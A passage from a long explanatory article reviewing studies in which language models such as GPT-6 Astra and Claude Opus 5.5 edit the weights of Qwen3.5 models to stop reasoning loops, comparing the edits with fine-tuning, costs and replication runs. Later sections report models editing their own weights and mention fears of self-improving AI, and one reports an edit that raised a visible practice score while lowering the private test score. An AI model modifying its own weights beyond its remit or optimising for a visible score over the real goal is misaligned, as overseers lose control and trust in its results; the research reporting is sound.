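Researchers had also used similar edits to change how long a model reasons. Syed points to ThinkEdit, which finds a direction associated with reasoning length and edits the output matrices of about 4% of a model's attention heads. ThinkEdit was designed for models that stop reasoning too soon, which is nearly the opposite of Qwen3.5-0.8B's fault.

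Other methods turn steering into a permanent change to the weights. *Steer2Edit* converts a steering vector into a separate rank-one edit for each selected attention head or MLP neuron, without any training, to avoid the side effects of pushing equally hard everywhere. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) was published in October, the month before the MIT post. It goes beyond Astra's edit by letting the direction of the push, as well as its size, vary with the current activations. Zhu and Khalili prove that a single update to the weights can reproduce this steering exactly, so the model runs no slower. They tested it on truthfulness and sycophancy, among other behaviours.

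An MLP is a natural place to store steering vectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, interpret each MLP neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". In their experiments, steering models with the vectors that individual neurons write worked about as well as trained methods. Editing a column changes a steering vector the model already has, which makes it less surprising that Barry needed only eight columns per layer.

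Takehi and colleagues could fairly reply that they never claimed to have invented a new kind of edit. They define weight-space programming as work done by a language model that reasons about another network's weights. Earlier papers on steering don't show a language model doing this.

The earlier papers are relevant to the researchers' larger prediction. The MIT post contrasts Astra's reasoning with "tiny symbolic optimizers like Adam or Muon", two of the standard algorithms for training neural networks, and predicts that language models will soon optimise weights instead. But choosing *v* was the part of the Qwen repair that most resembled optimisation, and a small symbolic optimiser did it just as well as Astra in far less time. Astra's advantage was in setting up the problem by writing texts that isolated the fault. A language model that wrote such texts and then called a solver would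 probably have finished much sooner.

### Could a person have done it?

Goedecke argues that a competent researcher could have repaired Qwen and would have done it the way Astra did. The argument is sound, but Goedecke's account of the loops is wrong. Goedecke writes that Qwen began to loop after 32,000 tokens, solved every problem that needed fewer, and could keep working for longer after the edit. But the MIT researchers stopped every answer at 32,768 tokens, so no version of the model wrote anything longer, and a loop that began after 32,000 tokens could have affected at most the last 768.

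Researchers also have the skills to make such an edit. Honnibal points out that machine-learning engineers often write short programs to analyse or change a network's weights. Within 15 days of the MIT post, Barry had matched the Astra edit with an eighth as many weights, and Wang and colleagues had improved on it. They already had Astra's solution, so their results are stronger evidence that people understand such edits than that people would have found this one as quickly.

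Hindsight matters most for the choice of texts. Goedecke would have written some too, but said so after reading about Astra's method. Without that example, a researcher might well have averaged Qwen's real answers, since there were so many. By Barry's figures, the improvement on MATH-500 would then have been about four points smaller, but still very large.

The MIT researchers were describing their experiments as a whole when they wrote "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms", and the phrase fits some of those experiments better than the Qwen repair. In the experiments where Astra received raw weights as text, it had no calculator. Goedecke shows that three lines of Python can turn the first layer of a game-playing network into a heatmap, and thinks most people could guess the game from it. One reader on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, didn't find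 the heatmaps so obvious. Still, Astra had to do comparable arithmetic over thousands of numbers in its reasoning, which no person could do in their head. Goedecke calls this "superhuman mental mathematics, not superhuman AI research".

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly found that a language model that could run neither code nor the network seemed to rely on local arithmetic and prior expectations rather than tracing how signals flow through the weights.

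Astra's advantage in mental arithmetic mattered little in the Qwen repair, because Astra had Python, as a human researcher would. Given two layers to edit, conventional algorithms (a repetition detector and a linear program) also recover more than nine-tenths of Astra's gain on MATH-500. The Qwen repair has the largest practical effect of the eight experiments, but it is among the weakest evidence that Astra can do something with weights that people and ordinary algorithms cannot.

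### Does it matter that an AI did it alone?

An AI's ability to apply a familiar technique without help may be important even if any good specialist could do the same. Astra had some help at the start, including the hint about looping, but it designed and carried out the repair itself.

Goedecke thinks this will change little about how people do AI research, and compares it to a language model's ability to alter a compiled program. That ability is impressive, but programmers get better results by changing the source code and recompiling. Similarly, Goedecke argues, the best way to change a model's weights is to train it, and AI will speed up research mainly by improving training.

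The comparison works well for broad improvements, and Astra's failure to improve Gemma 3 270M supports it. It is less persuasive for repairs, because programmers do sometimes patch a compiled program to fix one known fault, and the Qwen edit is a patch of that kind. Whether such patches are worth making depends on how they compare with a short training run in time, computing and quality. Franzen notes that the MIT researchers have not shown any savings in time or computing.

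Goedecke also says that the excitement over the result comes from the idea of a superhuman ability to improve language models, which could lead to AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. But an AI that is only about as capable as a good researcher could also speed up research, because it could work through the night and run as many copies as someone is willing to pay for. Franzen reports that Maxime Fournes, who heads the campaign group Pause AI, told followers on X that successful weight editing could accelerate dangerous progress. That concern applies even if the technique is neither new nor beyond human ability.

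The Qwen loops are a good example of a fault that an unattended AI might usefully repair. The Qwen team knew about them and released the model anyway, most likely because nobody thought fixing the smallest model in the family was worth a specialist's time.

After criticism from readers, Goedecke added a note calling the work very impressive. Goedecke's view of AI progress had barely changed, though, because language models had already produced striking results on famous math problems. This is a reasonable response to the Qwen repair, since a model that can do research-level mathematics should be able to carry out a known procedure on a small network. The session is mostly useful as a detailed record of a model doing so.

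Astra succeeded on a convenient problem. The fault was visible in most answers, a program could grade every attempt, and pushing along a single direction was enough to correct the fault. Even so, only one of Astra's three runs on Qwen produced a strong edit. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an edit which improves a benchmark "may have been found by search rather than by understanding". Astra used both here, finding the direction by reasoning and then the columns by search.

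An edit found by search is as good as any other for someone who only wants a working model. An AI that succeeded only occasionally could still be useful for faults like this one, because users can tell from practice scores whether an edit has worked, and a failed session wastes little besides computing time. Those scores would not show side effects outside the practice problems, such as the small loss on MATH-500 with thinking off.

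## Comparison with fine-tuning

The MIT post doesn't compare the Astra edit with a fine-tuned model, and neither does the later work by Hu and colleagues, who had Astra edit the same model again.

Syed trained the missing baseline and published the results on 25 November, about three weeks after the MIT post. The study has one author, covers one small model and used about $49 of rented computing, and some of its tests are limited. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model by other methods, so their results help check several of the findings.

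### Training a few weights

Fine-tuning needs examples of the desired behaviour, but Qwen hardly ever finishes an answer in thinking mode. Syed therefore took Qwen's own correct answers to MATH training problems and rewrote them in thinking format, with some reasoning, the marker that ends it, and then the answer. These examples can teach Qwen to finish its answers but are unlikely to teach it new mathematics, because no stronger model contributed to them.

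Syed let training change only a small number of weights. To choose them, Syed computed gradients on the examples, ignored their signs and added up the sizes for each weight:

$$s_i = \sum_n \left|\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial w_i}\right|$$

Here *L* is the error on one part of the training data and *w* is a weight. A high total means that small changes to that weight strongly affect how likely the model is to write the finished answers. Training then adjusts only the weights with the highest totals. A 2021 method called the FISH mask also trains only the highest-scoring weights, with a slightly different score.

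The sets ranged from 140 weights to 139,750, slightly more than in the Astra edit. Syed tested them in thinking mode with only 4,096 tokens per answer:

| Weights that training could change | MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.4% |
| 140 to 139,750 with the largest gradients | 39.0–45.5% |
| 1,398 at random positions | 16.3% |
| 139,750 at random positions | 43.4% |
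| Rank-16 LoRA | 41.0% |

Training took between two and nine minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and 50 examples were enough.

Nearly all of the original model's 15.4% comes from credit given to unfinished responses, so the table understates how much the training helps someone who needs a finished answer.

The choice of weights matters when only a few are trained. In the two rows with random positions, training 1,398 weights leaves the score about where it started, while training 139,750 works as well as training chosen ones. Astra had no gradients to use in setting each weight, so it still needed a good idea of where to edit.

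LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a popular and cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank is the number of columns in *B*, which is also the number of rows in *A*. For one of Qwen's MLP output matrices, with 1,024 rows and 3,584 columns, a rank-16 LoRA trains 16 × (1,024 + 3,584) = 73,728 numbers instead of 3.7 million. At rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, which is the form of the Astra edit in each layer, so training could in principle have produced the same edit. Syed trained the rank-16 version only once, so its score of 41.0% is imprecise, but it falls within the range of the sparse edits. Almost any training on finished answers seems to fix this fault.

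### A constant push

The largest gradients turned out to cluster in an odd place. In each of the first three layers, they concentrated on one channel, the one whose value changes least from token to token. (A channel is one of a layer's internal activations, and it writes into the residual stream through its own column of weights.)

Suppose such a channel has an activation *h* that stays close to some value *c*. If training changes its column by Δ*w*, the stream changes by

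$$h\,\Delta w \approx c\,\Delta w$$

which is nearly the same vector at every token. For example, if the activation is 10.0 at one token and 10.2 at the next, raising one weight in the column by 0.1 raises the matching number in the stream by 1.00 and then by 1.02.

Qwen's linear layers have no bias terms, so a nearly constant channel is the closest thing to a bias that training can produce by changing the existing weights. The phrase "bias in disguise" in Syed's title refers to this channel.

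The way gradients add up explains why training would settle on these channels. The gradient for the weight that connects channel *j* to the *i*-th number of the stream is a sum over the tokens *t* of a text:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t g_i(t)\,h_j(t)$$

Here *g* is how fast the error would change if that number in the stream changed at that token. Suppose the same change would reduce the error at three tokens, with *g* equal to 1 at each. A channel with activations of 2, 2 and 2 gets a gradient of 6, while one with activations of 2, −2 and 2 gets only 2 because its contributions partly cancel. A channel with large, steady activations therefore gets the biggest gradient when the same change would reduce the error at every token in the training examples.

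Syed tested this explanation on a version of the edit that changed only four columns. The edited model was about as accurate as the unedited model with three fixed vectors added to its residual stream as it ran. The test used only 96 problems, and Syed didn't check whether the parts of the larger edits outside those columns also act as constants. An attempt to pack all the vectors into a single column failed, so the layer where each vector enters matters, but Syed doesn't know exactly why.

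The Astra edit acts much later in the model than Syed's training does, and it pushes along the loop direction, which Syed's training hardly affects. The edit's push also varies from token to token, but that difference probably matters least, since a constant steering vector works as well.

### Short answers and long ones

Under the MIT protocol, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer, Syed reports strict scores of 52.1% for Astra's edit and 45.6–45.7% for the trained edits at full strength. Syed tested only two answers per problem, but the gap of more than six points is too large to be due to chance.

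The order reverses at lower token limits. At 4,096 tokens, the trained edit scores 39.5% and the Astra edit 6.7%. The trained edits stay ahead at every limit up to about 16,000 tokens, and Astra's overtakes them somewhere between there and 32,768. A comparison at only one limit could therefore favor either kind of edit.

Multiplying the token limit by eight raises the trained edit's score by about six points and the Astra edit's by about 45. Yang and colleagues raised the limit further, to Qwen's recommended 81,920 tokens, and the Astra edit gained another five points, reaching 56.2%. The original model gained 0.2 points from the same increase and finished only one of the 454 answers that had reached the shorter limit, so its loops are endless for practical purposes.

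The difference probably arises because the trained edit makes Qwen think much less. It was trained on answers that came to an end, and a model that learns to imitate them will close its reasoning early, even when the problem needs more. Syed finds that the trained edits make thinking mode roughly as good as non-thinking mode at most limits. Yang and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned the whole model on answers it had written with thinking off. On the MATH-500 problems where the original always loops, the fine-tuned model scored 43.1% with thinking on, while the original scored 41.1% with thinking off.

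The MIT researchers had ruled out this kind of solution. Their instructions, which Yang and colleagues reproduce, told Astra not to make the model skip its thinking or close it early regardless of the problem. Syed's training had no such rule. The difference doesn't matter to a user who wants quick answers, but it means the trained edit may be a solution to an easier problem than the one Astra had.

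The rates of finished and correct answers fit this account. In Syed's run, the Astra edit finished 68% of its answers, and about 77% of those were right. Yang and colleagues compared the edit with the original model in direct mode. The original finished 86% of its answers and the edit 69%, but on problems where both finished, the edit was right 77.5% of the time and the original 65.2%. The edit's advantage at long token limits therefore comes from the accuracy of its finished answers, which more than makes up for finishing fewer. Syed also says that the edit "reasons better" when given 32k tokens.

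### Fine-tuning the whole model

Yang and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen in which every weight could change. For one group, they gave the original model a bonus for closing its thinking, then trained on the answers that were finished and correct. For another, they used distillation, training the small model on 3,159 correct solutions to training problems written by the larger Qwen3.5-9B.

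They compared all of these on the problems where the original model had looped in every attempt, with strict scoring and the MIT settings:

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 (426 problems) | GSM8K (934) | MMLU-Pro mathematics (842) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking off | 41.1% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Trained on its own direct answers | 43.1% | 50.7% | 38.7% |
| Trained on its own answers with thinking cut short | 37.4–40.6% | 54.6–57.2% | 24.7–28.9% |
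| Astra edit | 43.8% | 57.2% | 43.5% |
| Distilled from Qwen3.5-9B | 46.8–48.1% | 66.5–67.3% | 39.5–40.2% |

The Astra edit equals or beats every version that learned only from Qwen's own answers, although each of those was trained with gradients on about a thousand answers. Distillation from a better model beats the edit by three or four points on MATH-500 and by nearly ten on GSM8K.

Of the models compared, the one with Astra's edit does best on the multiple-choice mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, mostly because it finishes more of its answers. It completed 79% of them, compared with 62–64% for the distilled models and 35–44% for those trained on answers with the thinking cut short. None of the training data was multiple-choice, so the fine-tuned models may have learned to stop only on the kinds of problem they were trained on. Astra's edit came from a few texts about looping in general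 and seems to depend less on the format of the question.

The trained repairs carry over from MATH to GSM8K. Four of the models trained on shortened thinking had only MATH problems in their training data, and they got 55–57% of the looping GSM8K problems right. Two others, whose training data also included 564 GSM8K answers, did no better, at 55–56%.

On code, however, Syed's training showed no sign of a benefit. With thinking off, the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell from 34.1% to 29.3%. Chance could easily produce this drop of eight problems out of 164 (*p* = 0.15).

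#### When the model has something to learn

The edit compares less well with LoRA on tasks that require more than finishing an answer. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) tests both on two kinds of spatial reasoning, using the published Astra edit and the same small Qwen model. Astra's edit improved both tasks, but five attempts to extend it with further calculated edits brought no additional gain. A rank-1 LoRA, which trains about as many numbers as those edits change, reached the maximum score on one task and came close on the other. A very small trained change can therefore improve a narrow skill much more than repairing the loops does.

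*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports edits that outscored fine-tuning. Frontier models made the edits with sixteen labelled examples of a task and no gradients. On a model with 7 billion weights, the six edits they completed averaged 89.7%, against 73.0% for LoRA and 79.0% for a trained rank-1 update.

But the editors knew what the task was, in addition to having the sixteen examples. When they could use only the examples, only the strongest editor stayed close to fine-tuning. The average also leaves out runs that never produced a finished edit. The paper concludes that weight-space programming "adds legibility, not accuracy", meaning that people can see what the edit does by looking at the weights. This conclusion also applies to the Qwen repair. Astra's edit has a short formula and a stated purpose,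 while Syed had to investigate separately to learn what gradient descent had done.

### Adding the two edits together

An edit is a list of changes to weights, so anyone can add two edits to the same model. Syed took the Astra edit and added the trained 139,750-weight edit at half strength:

$$W' = W + \Delta W_{\text{Astra}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta W_{\text{trained}}$$

The combined model scored 62.2% on MATH-500 under the MIT protocol, again with strict scoring. The Astra edit alone scored 52.1%, and the half-strength trained edit alone scored 46.7%. The combined model used about 11,000 tokens per answer, half as many as the Astra edit.

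The 62.2% is probably a little too high, because Syed tried the trained edit at full, half and quarter strength and chose the best by its MATH-500 score, without confirming the choice on separate problems. But both of the weaker strengths also beat the Astra edit, by at least 7.7 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the best strength.

With the Astra edit, the model leaves about a third of its answers unfinished. Adding an edit that makes it stop sooner should let it finish some of these correctly, which explains part of the improvement. If the combined model got about a third of the unfinished answers right and changed nothing else, its score would rise by about ten points.

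That doesn't explain why the combined model is so much better than the trained edit. Turning thinking off also stops most of the loops, and gives scores between 41% and 52%. A repair that only made the model finish its answers should score in the same range, as the trained edits do. The combined model scores at least ten points above that range. The most natural explanation is that the Astra edit leaves the model able to think at length and benefit from it, and the trained edit keeps that thinking from running on too long.

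In that sense the Astra edit does more than stop loops, since cutting the reasoning off would stop them too. But Yang and colleagues have good evidence that the edit did not add ability. On problems that both versions finish, the edited model is no more accurate than the original at a temperature of 1.0, or than the original when a program ends its thinking after 8,192 tokens and makes it answer.

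#### Problems the original could not solve

Yang and colleagues also looked for problems that only an edited model could solve. They gave the original model 32 attempts at each of the 426 MATH-500 problems on which it had always looped, using eight changes to how it was run, such as turning thinking off, changing the temperature or interrupting a loop. It solved all but 101 at least once. If the Astra edit had added mathematical ability, one would expect the edited model to do well on those 101.

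With 32 attempts at each problem, the Astra edit solved 36 problems. The original model solved 55 with 32 fresh attempts at each and thinking off. The edit still trails by 21 problems after an adjustment for how often each version finishes. On another 101 problems, from GSM8K, the edit solved 41 and the original solved 59.

The test can sometimes detect new ability. The distilled models solved 72 or 73 of the GSM8K problems, clearly more than the original solved with repeated attempts. On MATH-500 they solved 44–52, fewer than the original's 55, although they were distilled from a model much better at mathematics. The test could therefore miss a modest addition to Qwen's ability on MATH-500, but the results give no evidence of one.

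#### A simpler use of the same tokens

Because the Astra edit gives long answers, it can also be compared with other ways of using the same number of tokens. Yang and colleagues had the original model answer each problem four times with thinking off, using up to 8,192 tokens per answer, and took the most common result. This majority vote scored 56.1% on MATH-500 with about 15,000 tokens per problem, while a single answer from the Astra edit scored 51.7% with about 22,000. The two methods tied on GSM8K, and the Astra edit scored 5.5 points higher on MMLU-Pro mathematics.

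Syed's combined model, which has both Astra's edit and one made by gradient descent, appears to do better than the vote on MATH-500, scoring 62.2% with about 11,000 tokens. The two results come from different studies, but Syed's scoring is stricter, so if anything the comparison understates the combined model's advantage. The combined model is the best version of Qwen3.5-0.8B in either study.

### Training against loops in a larger model

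Makers of small models were already training them not to loop before the MIT post. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, describes a method that targets the exact token where a loop begins.

The company's program first has a model answer problems that tend to cause loops. It flags a passage that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters, and finds the first token of the first repeat. This token is often an ordinary word such as "the" or "So", or a word that begins a new line of thought, such as "Wait". The program then collects up to 20 other tokens to which the model gave a high probability at that point. Training lowers the probability of the token that began the loop and raises the probabilities of the alternatives, with a penalty for changing those of the rest of the vocabulary.

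With this method, Liquid AI cut the rate of loops in Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1% when the model always picks the most likely token. In an early version of its own LFM2.5-2.6B, the rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. Both models' test scores rose. The company attributes its own model's gain entirely to the reduction in loops, because the training data teaches nothing about mathematics or code.

These results don't show how well the method would work on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The 4-billion-weight model finishes most of its answers without help, while the smaller one loops nearly every time, and the other tokens it could choose at the start of a loop may only lead into another loop. Liquid AI has seen a milder form of this problem, in which different tokens sometimes begin to trigger loops after one round of training. A further round helps, but training for too long damages the model and can create new loops.

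The method takes more work than Astra's edit or Syed's training. It trains LoRA matrices of rank 128–256 on every attention and MLP block and on the output layer, using up to 20,000 examples. That is still a small job for a company about to release a model. The method is also closer to what the MIT task required than Syed's training is, because it acts at the point where the reasoning goes wrong and doesn't teach the model to think less.

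### What each edit cost

Syed generated the pool of answers in 57.6 minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and then trained for two to nine minutes, so a trained edit takes about an hour on one GPU. It might take much less, since 50 examples are enough, but Syed didn't measure how long it takes to produce only 50. The main study cost about $30, including all its controls and failed runs, so a single edit can't have cost more than a few dollars.

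Yang and colleagues report that Astra's session used 86.8 million input tokens and 2.9 million output tokens. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so the output would cost $145. The input averaged about 550,000 tokens per turn, and OpenAI doubles its input prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens, to $20 per million, or $2 per million for text cached from an earlier turn. The whole session would therefore cost about $320 if nearly all the input came from the cache, and about $1,900 if none did. The cost was probably closer to $320, because an agent resends mostly the same conversation at every turn. Neither figure includes the cost of the GPU that ran Qwen.

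On these estimates, Astra's edit cost perhaps a hundred times as much as Syed's. Editing with a frontier model can cost less, though. Kundu paid $83.38 for all ten experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, including three edits of Qwen3.5-0.8B that each raised its MATH-500 score above 50%.

For anyone who uses the model heavily, the length of its answers soon matters more than the cost of making the edit, because the user pays for the Astra edit's long answers every time. Adding the trained edit halves that running cost and raises the score, which saves a heavy user more than making either edit more cheaply could.

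Astra might have an advantage in human time, but nobody recorded the hours. Syed already knew from the MIT post that a small edit could work, but still had to decide what data to use, how to reformat it, which weights to train and when to stop. Astra made the equivalent decisions itself.

The advantage is smaller than it looks because language models can also help with fine-tuning. Claude, for example, helped Syed write the experiment code. An agent like Astra could presumably have collected Qwen's finished answers and launched a training run with little supervision if the MIT rules had not forbidden it.

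## Later editing runs: whether the result recurs

The MIT experiment produced one strong edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B in three runs. Three other studies have since asked language models to repair the same small model, which makes eleven runs in all:

| Study | Editor | Gain on MATH-500 in each run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 4.4, 6.2, 40.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 5.0, 27.3, 29.5 |
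| Kundu | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.7, 48.5, 51.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | gpt-6.1-sol | 35.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.7 |

Eight of the eleven runs gained more than 25 points, and the other three gained between 4 and 7. So the result recurs, and it doesn't depend on GPT-6 Astra. But Astra found a strong edit in only three of its six runs.

The table doesn't reliably show which editor is best, because the rules differed between studies. Claude's edits raised the score about twice as much in Kundu's study as in Yang and colleagues' study. In Kundu's study, Claude changed the final norm, which rescales the residual stream just before the model chooses a token. This change has the same effect as raising the temperature, and it alone brought the score to 21–22%. Claude got the rest of the gain by changing how readily the model writes "Wait" or ends its thinking. Hu and colleagues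 blocked edits to the final norm and kept the MIT rule against closing the thinking early.

### Three more mathematics edits by Astra

Hu and colleagues gave Astra 50 forward passes per run, up to 300 Python runs and no gradients, and tested the results under the MIT protocol. In their prompt, they listed many possible kinds of failure, from faulty calculation to unfinished answers, and said that repetition was "neither required nor the default diagnosis". Two of the three mathematics runs used this broad prompt from the start and gained 27 and 29 points. The third began with instructions that focused on loops, which the researchers broadened only after 46 passes, and it gained 5. The MIT run therefore probably didn't succeed because of the hint about looping in its prompt.

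All three edits make the model less likely to write "Wait". The best one changes a single column of the MLP output matrix in layer 23, the last layer, where whatever the model writes goes almost straight into the choice of the next token. Astra took the model's stored vectors for five words of doubt ("Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe", "Perhaps") and averaged them. It then subtracted the average for eight words that move an argument forward, such as "Therefore" and "Next". After scaling, this gives a doubt direction *d*, which Astra subtracted from column 507:

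$$x \leftarrow x + Wh - h_{507}\,d$$

As in the MIT session's edit, the size of the push depends on how active the neuron is. Astra took this direction from the stored weights, so it didn't need paired texts, but it needed forward passes to find a suitable column. An earlier attempt on column 40 cut the number of correct answers from six to one.

Astra tested the edit more carefully than it had in the MIT session. On 48 practice problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the results were:

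| Change to column 507 | Correct answers out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Subtract the doubt direction | 20 |
| Delete the column | 4 |
| Add half the doubt direction | 0 |
| Subtract a random direction of the same size | 10 |

The random edit is the same size as the real one, which Astra may not have ensured in the MIT session. The chosen direction did twice as well as the random one, but the test used only one random direction and 48 problems, so the margin of error is wide. Pushing the model towards doubt left it with no correct answers, which is good evidence that the direction matters.

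On 1,152 fresh practice problems, the edit raised the number of correct answers from 126 to 484. The edited model solved 377 problems that the original had got wrong and missed 19 that the original had got right. Neither version solved any of 64 problems from the AIME, a much harder American school competition. The edit brought out a great deal that the model could already do, and there is no sign that it gave the model new abilities.

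Yang and colleagues found the same for the edits by gpt-6.1-sol and Claude. On the MATH-500 problems where the original model always loops, over 99% of each edited model's correct answers were to problems that the original had also solved in 32 attempts with other settings. Both edited models scored lower than the original with thinking turned off, by 5.9 and 15.4 points.

### Other tasks and a larger model

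Hu and colleagues also had Astra edit the small model for six other tests, and Qwen3.5-9B for all seven. With the two extra mathematics runs, that makes 16. Astra could submit the original weights if it didn't trust any of its edits, and it did so six times:

| Test | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (best of three runs for 0.8B) | 8.4% → 37.8% | Kept original (97.7%) |
| IFEval | 21.4% → 58.1% | 89.3% → 91.1% |
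| SciBench (university science problems) | 1.4% → 18.5% | 72.5% → 75.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 25.3% → 29.7% | Kept original (80.1%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Kept original (34.2%) | Kept original (82.9%) |
| MedXpertQA (medical questions) | Kept original (10.6%) | Kept original (34.6%) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0% → 0% | 1.5% → 3.1% |

Four of the 16 runs gained more than five points, all on the small model. Another five gained between 1.5 and 5 points, and one submitted an edit that changed nothing on the test. The smallest gains may be due to chance. On SciCode, for example, the larger model's rise is equivalent to solving two of the 65 tasks instead of one.

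Astra was right to reject its edits in the other six runs. When the researchers tested the rejected edits anyway, none gained more than about one point. Some had looked very good on practice problems. One raised the 9B model's score on a batch of mathematics problems from 55% to 84% but slightly lowered its MATH-500 score. The unedited model scores 97.7% on MATH-500, so the practice batch must have been much harder or had a much shorter token limit.

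The large gains seem to have a common source. When Hu and colleagues tried the single-column mathematics edit on SciBench, the model scored 21.5%, higher than with the edit Astra made for SciBench. The mathematics edit also raised the IFEval score by 12 points. One would expect this if the small model's main problem on all these tests is that it doesn't finish its answers.

Finishing more answers explains some of the gain in the larger model too. Astra multiplied one column of an MLP output matrix in the 9B model by −32 to improve its IFEval score. In 1,920 answers to held-out practice prompts, the number that ran out of tokens fell from 58 to 2, and the number of correct answers rose by 32. The 9B model rarely loops, so preventing loops could add few correct answers.

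In the small model's medical run, one edit cut the number of unfinished answers from 502 to 296 out of 3,072, but the number of correct answers also fell, from 1,376 to 1,356. Finishing more answers didn't help, presumably because the model lacked the medical knowledge to answer correctly.

#### Reading documents

*Edits Without Abilities* reports a harder test of whether an edit can supply a missing skill. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, which can also read images, on six tasks, most of which involved transcribing Arabic or English documents. Claude made two runs per task, with different budgets, and the researchers kept the test data on a separate machine.

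The biggest improvement was on English documents, where the rate of wrong characters fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The original model usually began its answer as a web page, and the edit made it begin in a format closer to the reference answers. For English handwriting, Claude noticed that the reference texts put a space before each punctuation mark and taught the model to do the same. That cut the rate of wrong words by about 40% but hardly changed the rate of wrong characters, because the model was reading the handwriting no better than before.

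The model reads Arabic handwriting badly, and it needed a real gain in skill to improve. Claude calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's preferred token would raise the average probability of the correct token only from 0.27 to 0.30. Claude's edit with 10 passes reduced the character error rate from 0.82 to 0.66 by making the output more consistent. Another edit, with 25 passes, increased the error rate to 0.90.

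On visual mathematics, helping the model finish its answers backfired. About two-thirds of the original model's replies reached the 256-token limit, so Claude made edits that shortened them. The larger-budget edit raised the score by about four points on practice problems that Claude had set aside, but lowered it from 24.8% to 17.1% on the private test. Claude saw only the practice score, which the shorter replies improved, but those replies left out reasoning that the harder test questions needed.

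### A model that edits its own weights

In the MIT experiment, a very strong model repaired a very weak one. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference in strength by having models edit themselves. This project was separate from the one by Hu and colleagues, with different researchers and editors. It used four sizes of Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights.

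Each session starts with a report on how the model fails at practice mathematics problems. The model can then run Python on its weights, read its own activations, or answer practice problems with and without its current edit. The edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds, so the model can see which answers the edit corrected and which it made wrong. The model is limited to 20 forward passes and 200 Python runs, and it cannot use gradients or optimisers.

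The largest model diagnosed itself much as Astra had diagnosed the small Qwen. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of its answers were unfinished, but 96% of the finished ones were right. After several edits to late layers made things worse, it averaged its layer 8 activations separately over 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. It then took the difference between the two averages and removed 5% of that direction from the layer's two output matrices. The researchers had supplied a function for this operation, which uses the same formula as the Astra edit, so the model had to find a direction and where to apply it but didn't have to work out the type of edit.

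That edit raised the score on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%, a barely significant gain. The researchers then added a step that tested the edit on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew its edit five times and submitted it three times. The two best edits gained 4.0 and 6.6 points, both much larger than chance would likely explain.

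The best edit only adds 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every linear-attention layer. Raising this bias makes a layer's compressed memory of earlier text fade faster. That might make it harder for the model to keep repeating itself, though the paper doesn't establish this. As with the small Qwen, much of the gain seems to come from finishing answers, since fewer ran out of tokens after the edit. In one example, the edited model answers where the original repeats a sentence 549 times without answering.

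Every session started from the original weights, so the later edits didn't build on the earlier ones. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions, but three edits of different quality made in random order would be in ascending order one time in six. The sessions show that the model can improve itself a little and usually detects when it has failed, but they don't yet show that its improvements accumulate.

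#### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails, it is hard to tell whether the editor made a mistake or the weights contained nothing to fix. Fan and colleagues therefore also damaged a copy of the model themselves, overwriting eight rows of one MLP output matrix with random numbers 200 times as large as usual. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model had to repair it and was told only that some values were corrupted.

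The 27B model first edited the early layers, which didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The largest was 1,397 times the median in layer 30, and no more than 162 times in any other output matrix. The model capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The damaged copy's score rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On six sets of image problems not used in the repair, the copy's score rose from 7.3% to 70.2%.

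Fan and colleagues then applied parts of the repair separately. Capping the values in layer 30 alone brought the score to 55.0%, while applying only the changes to the other 19 matrices left the copy broken. So the model identified the right matrix, but its other changes lowered the score by 22 points. The repair clearly removed an obstacle and added no ability. The damaged rows still hold random numbers, but these are now too small to overwhelm everything else. A short program that lists unusually large weights would find the problem.

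#### Does the ability appear only at scale?

None of the three smaller models repaired its damaged copy. Nearly all the 2B model's code failed, and it made no edit. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights. The 4B model withdrew its edits after they reduced its practice score to zero, while the 9B model submitted an edit that lowered its test score from 47.5% to 0%.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The damaged-copy test supports this fairly well, because all four sizes had the same token limit and only the largest succeeded. The evidence from self-improvement is weaker. The 27B model also withdrew its edit at the shared limit. It succeeded only in further sessions with a shorter limit, which allowed more tests, and the smaller models didn't get those sessions. The study shows a large difference between 9B and 27B in this family, but one session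 per task for each smaller size is too few to locate a threshold.

The improvement probably depends on the size of the editor rather than the size of the model being edited. Qwen3.5-0.8B is smaller than any of these models, and it improved greatly when Astra or Claude edited it.

### Adding an ability by adding new parts

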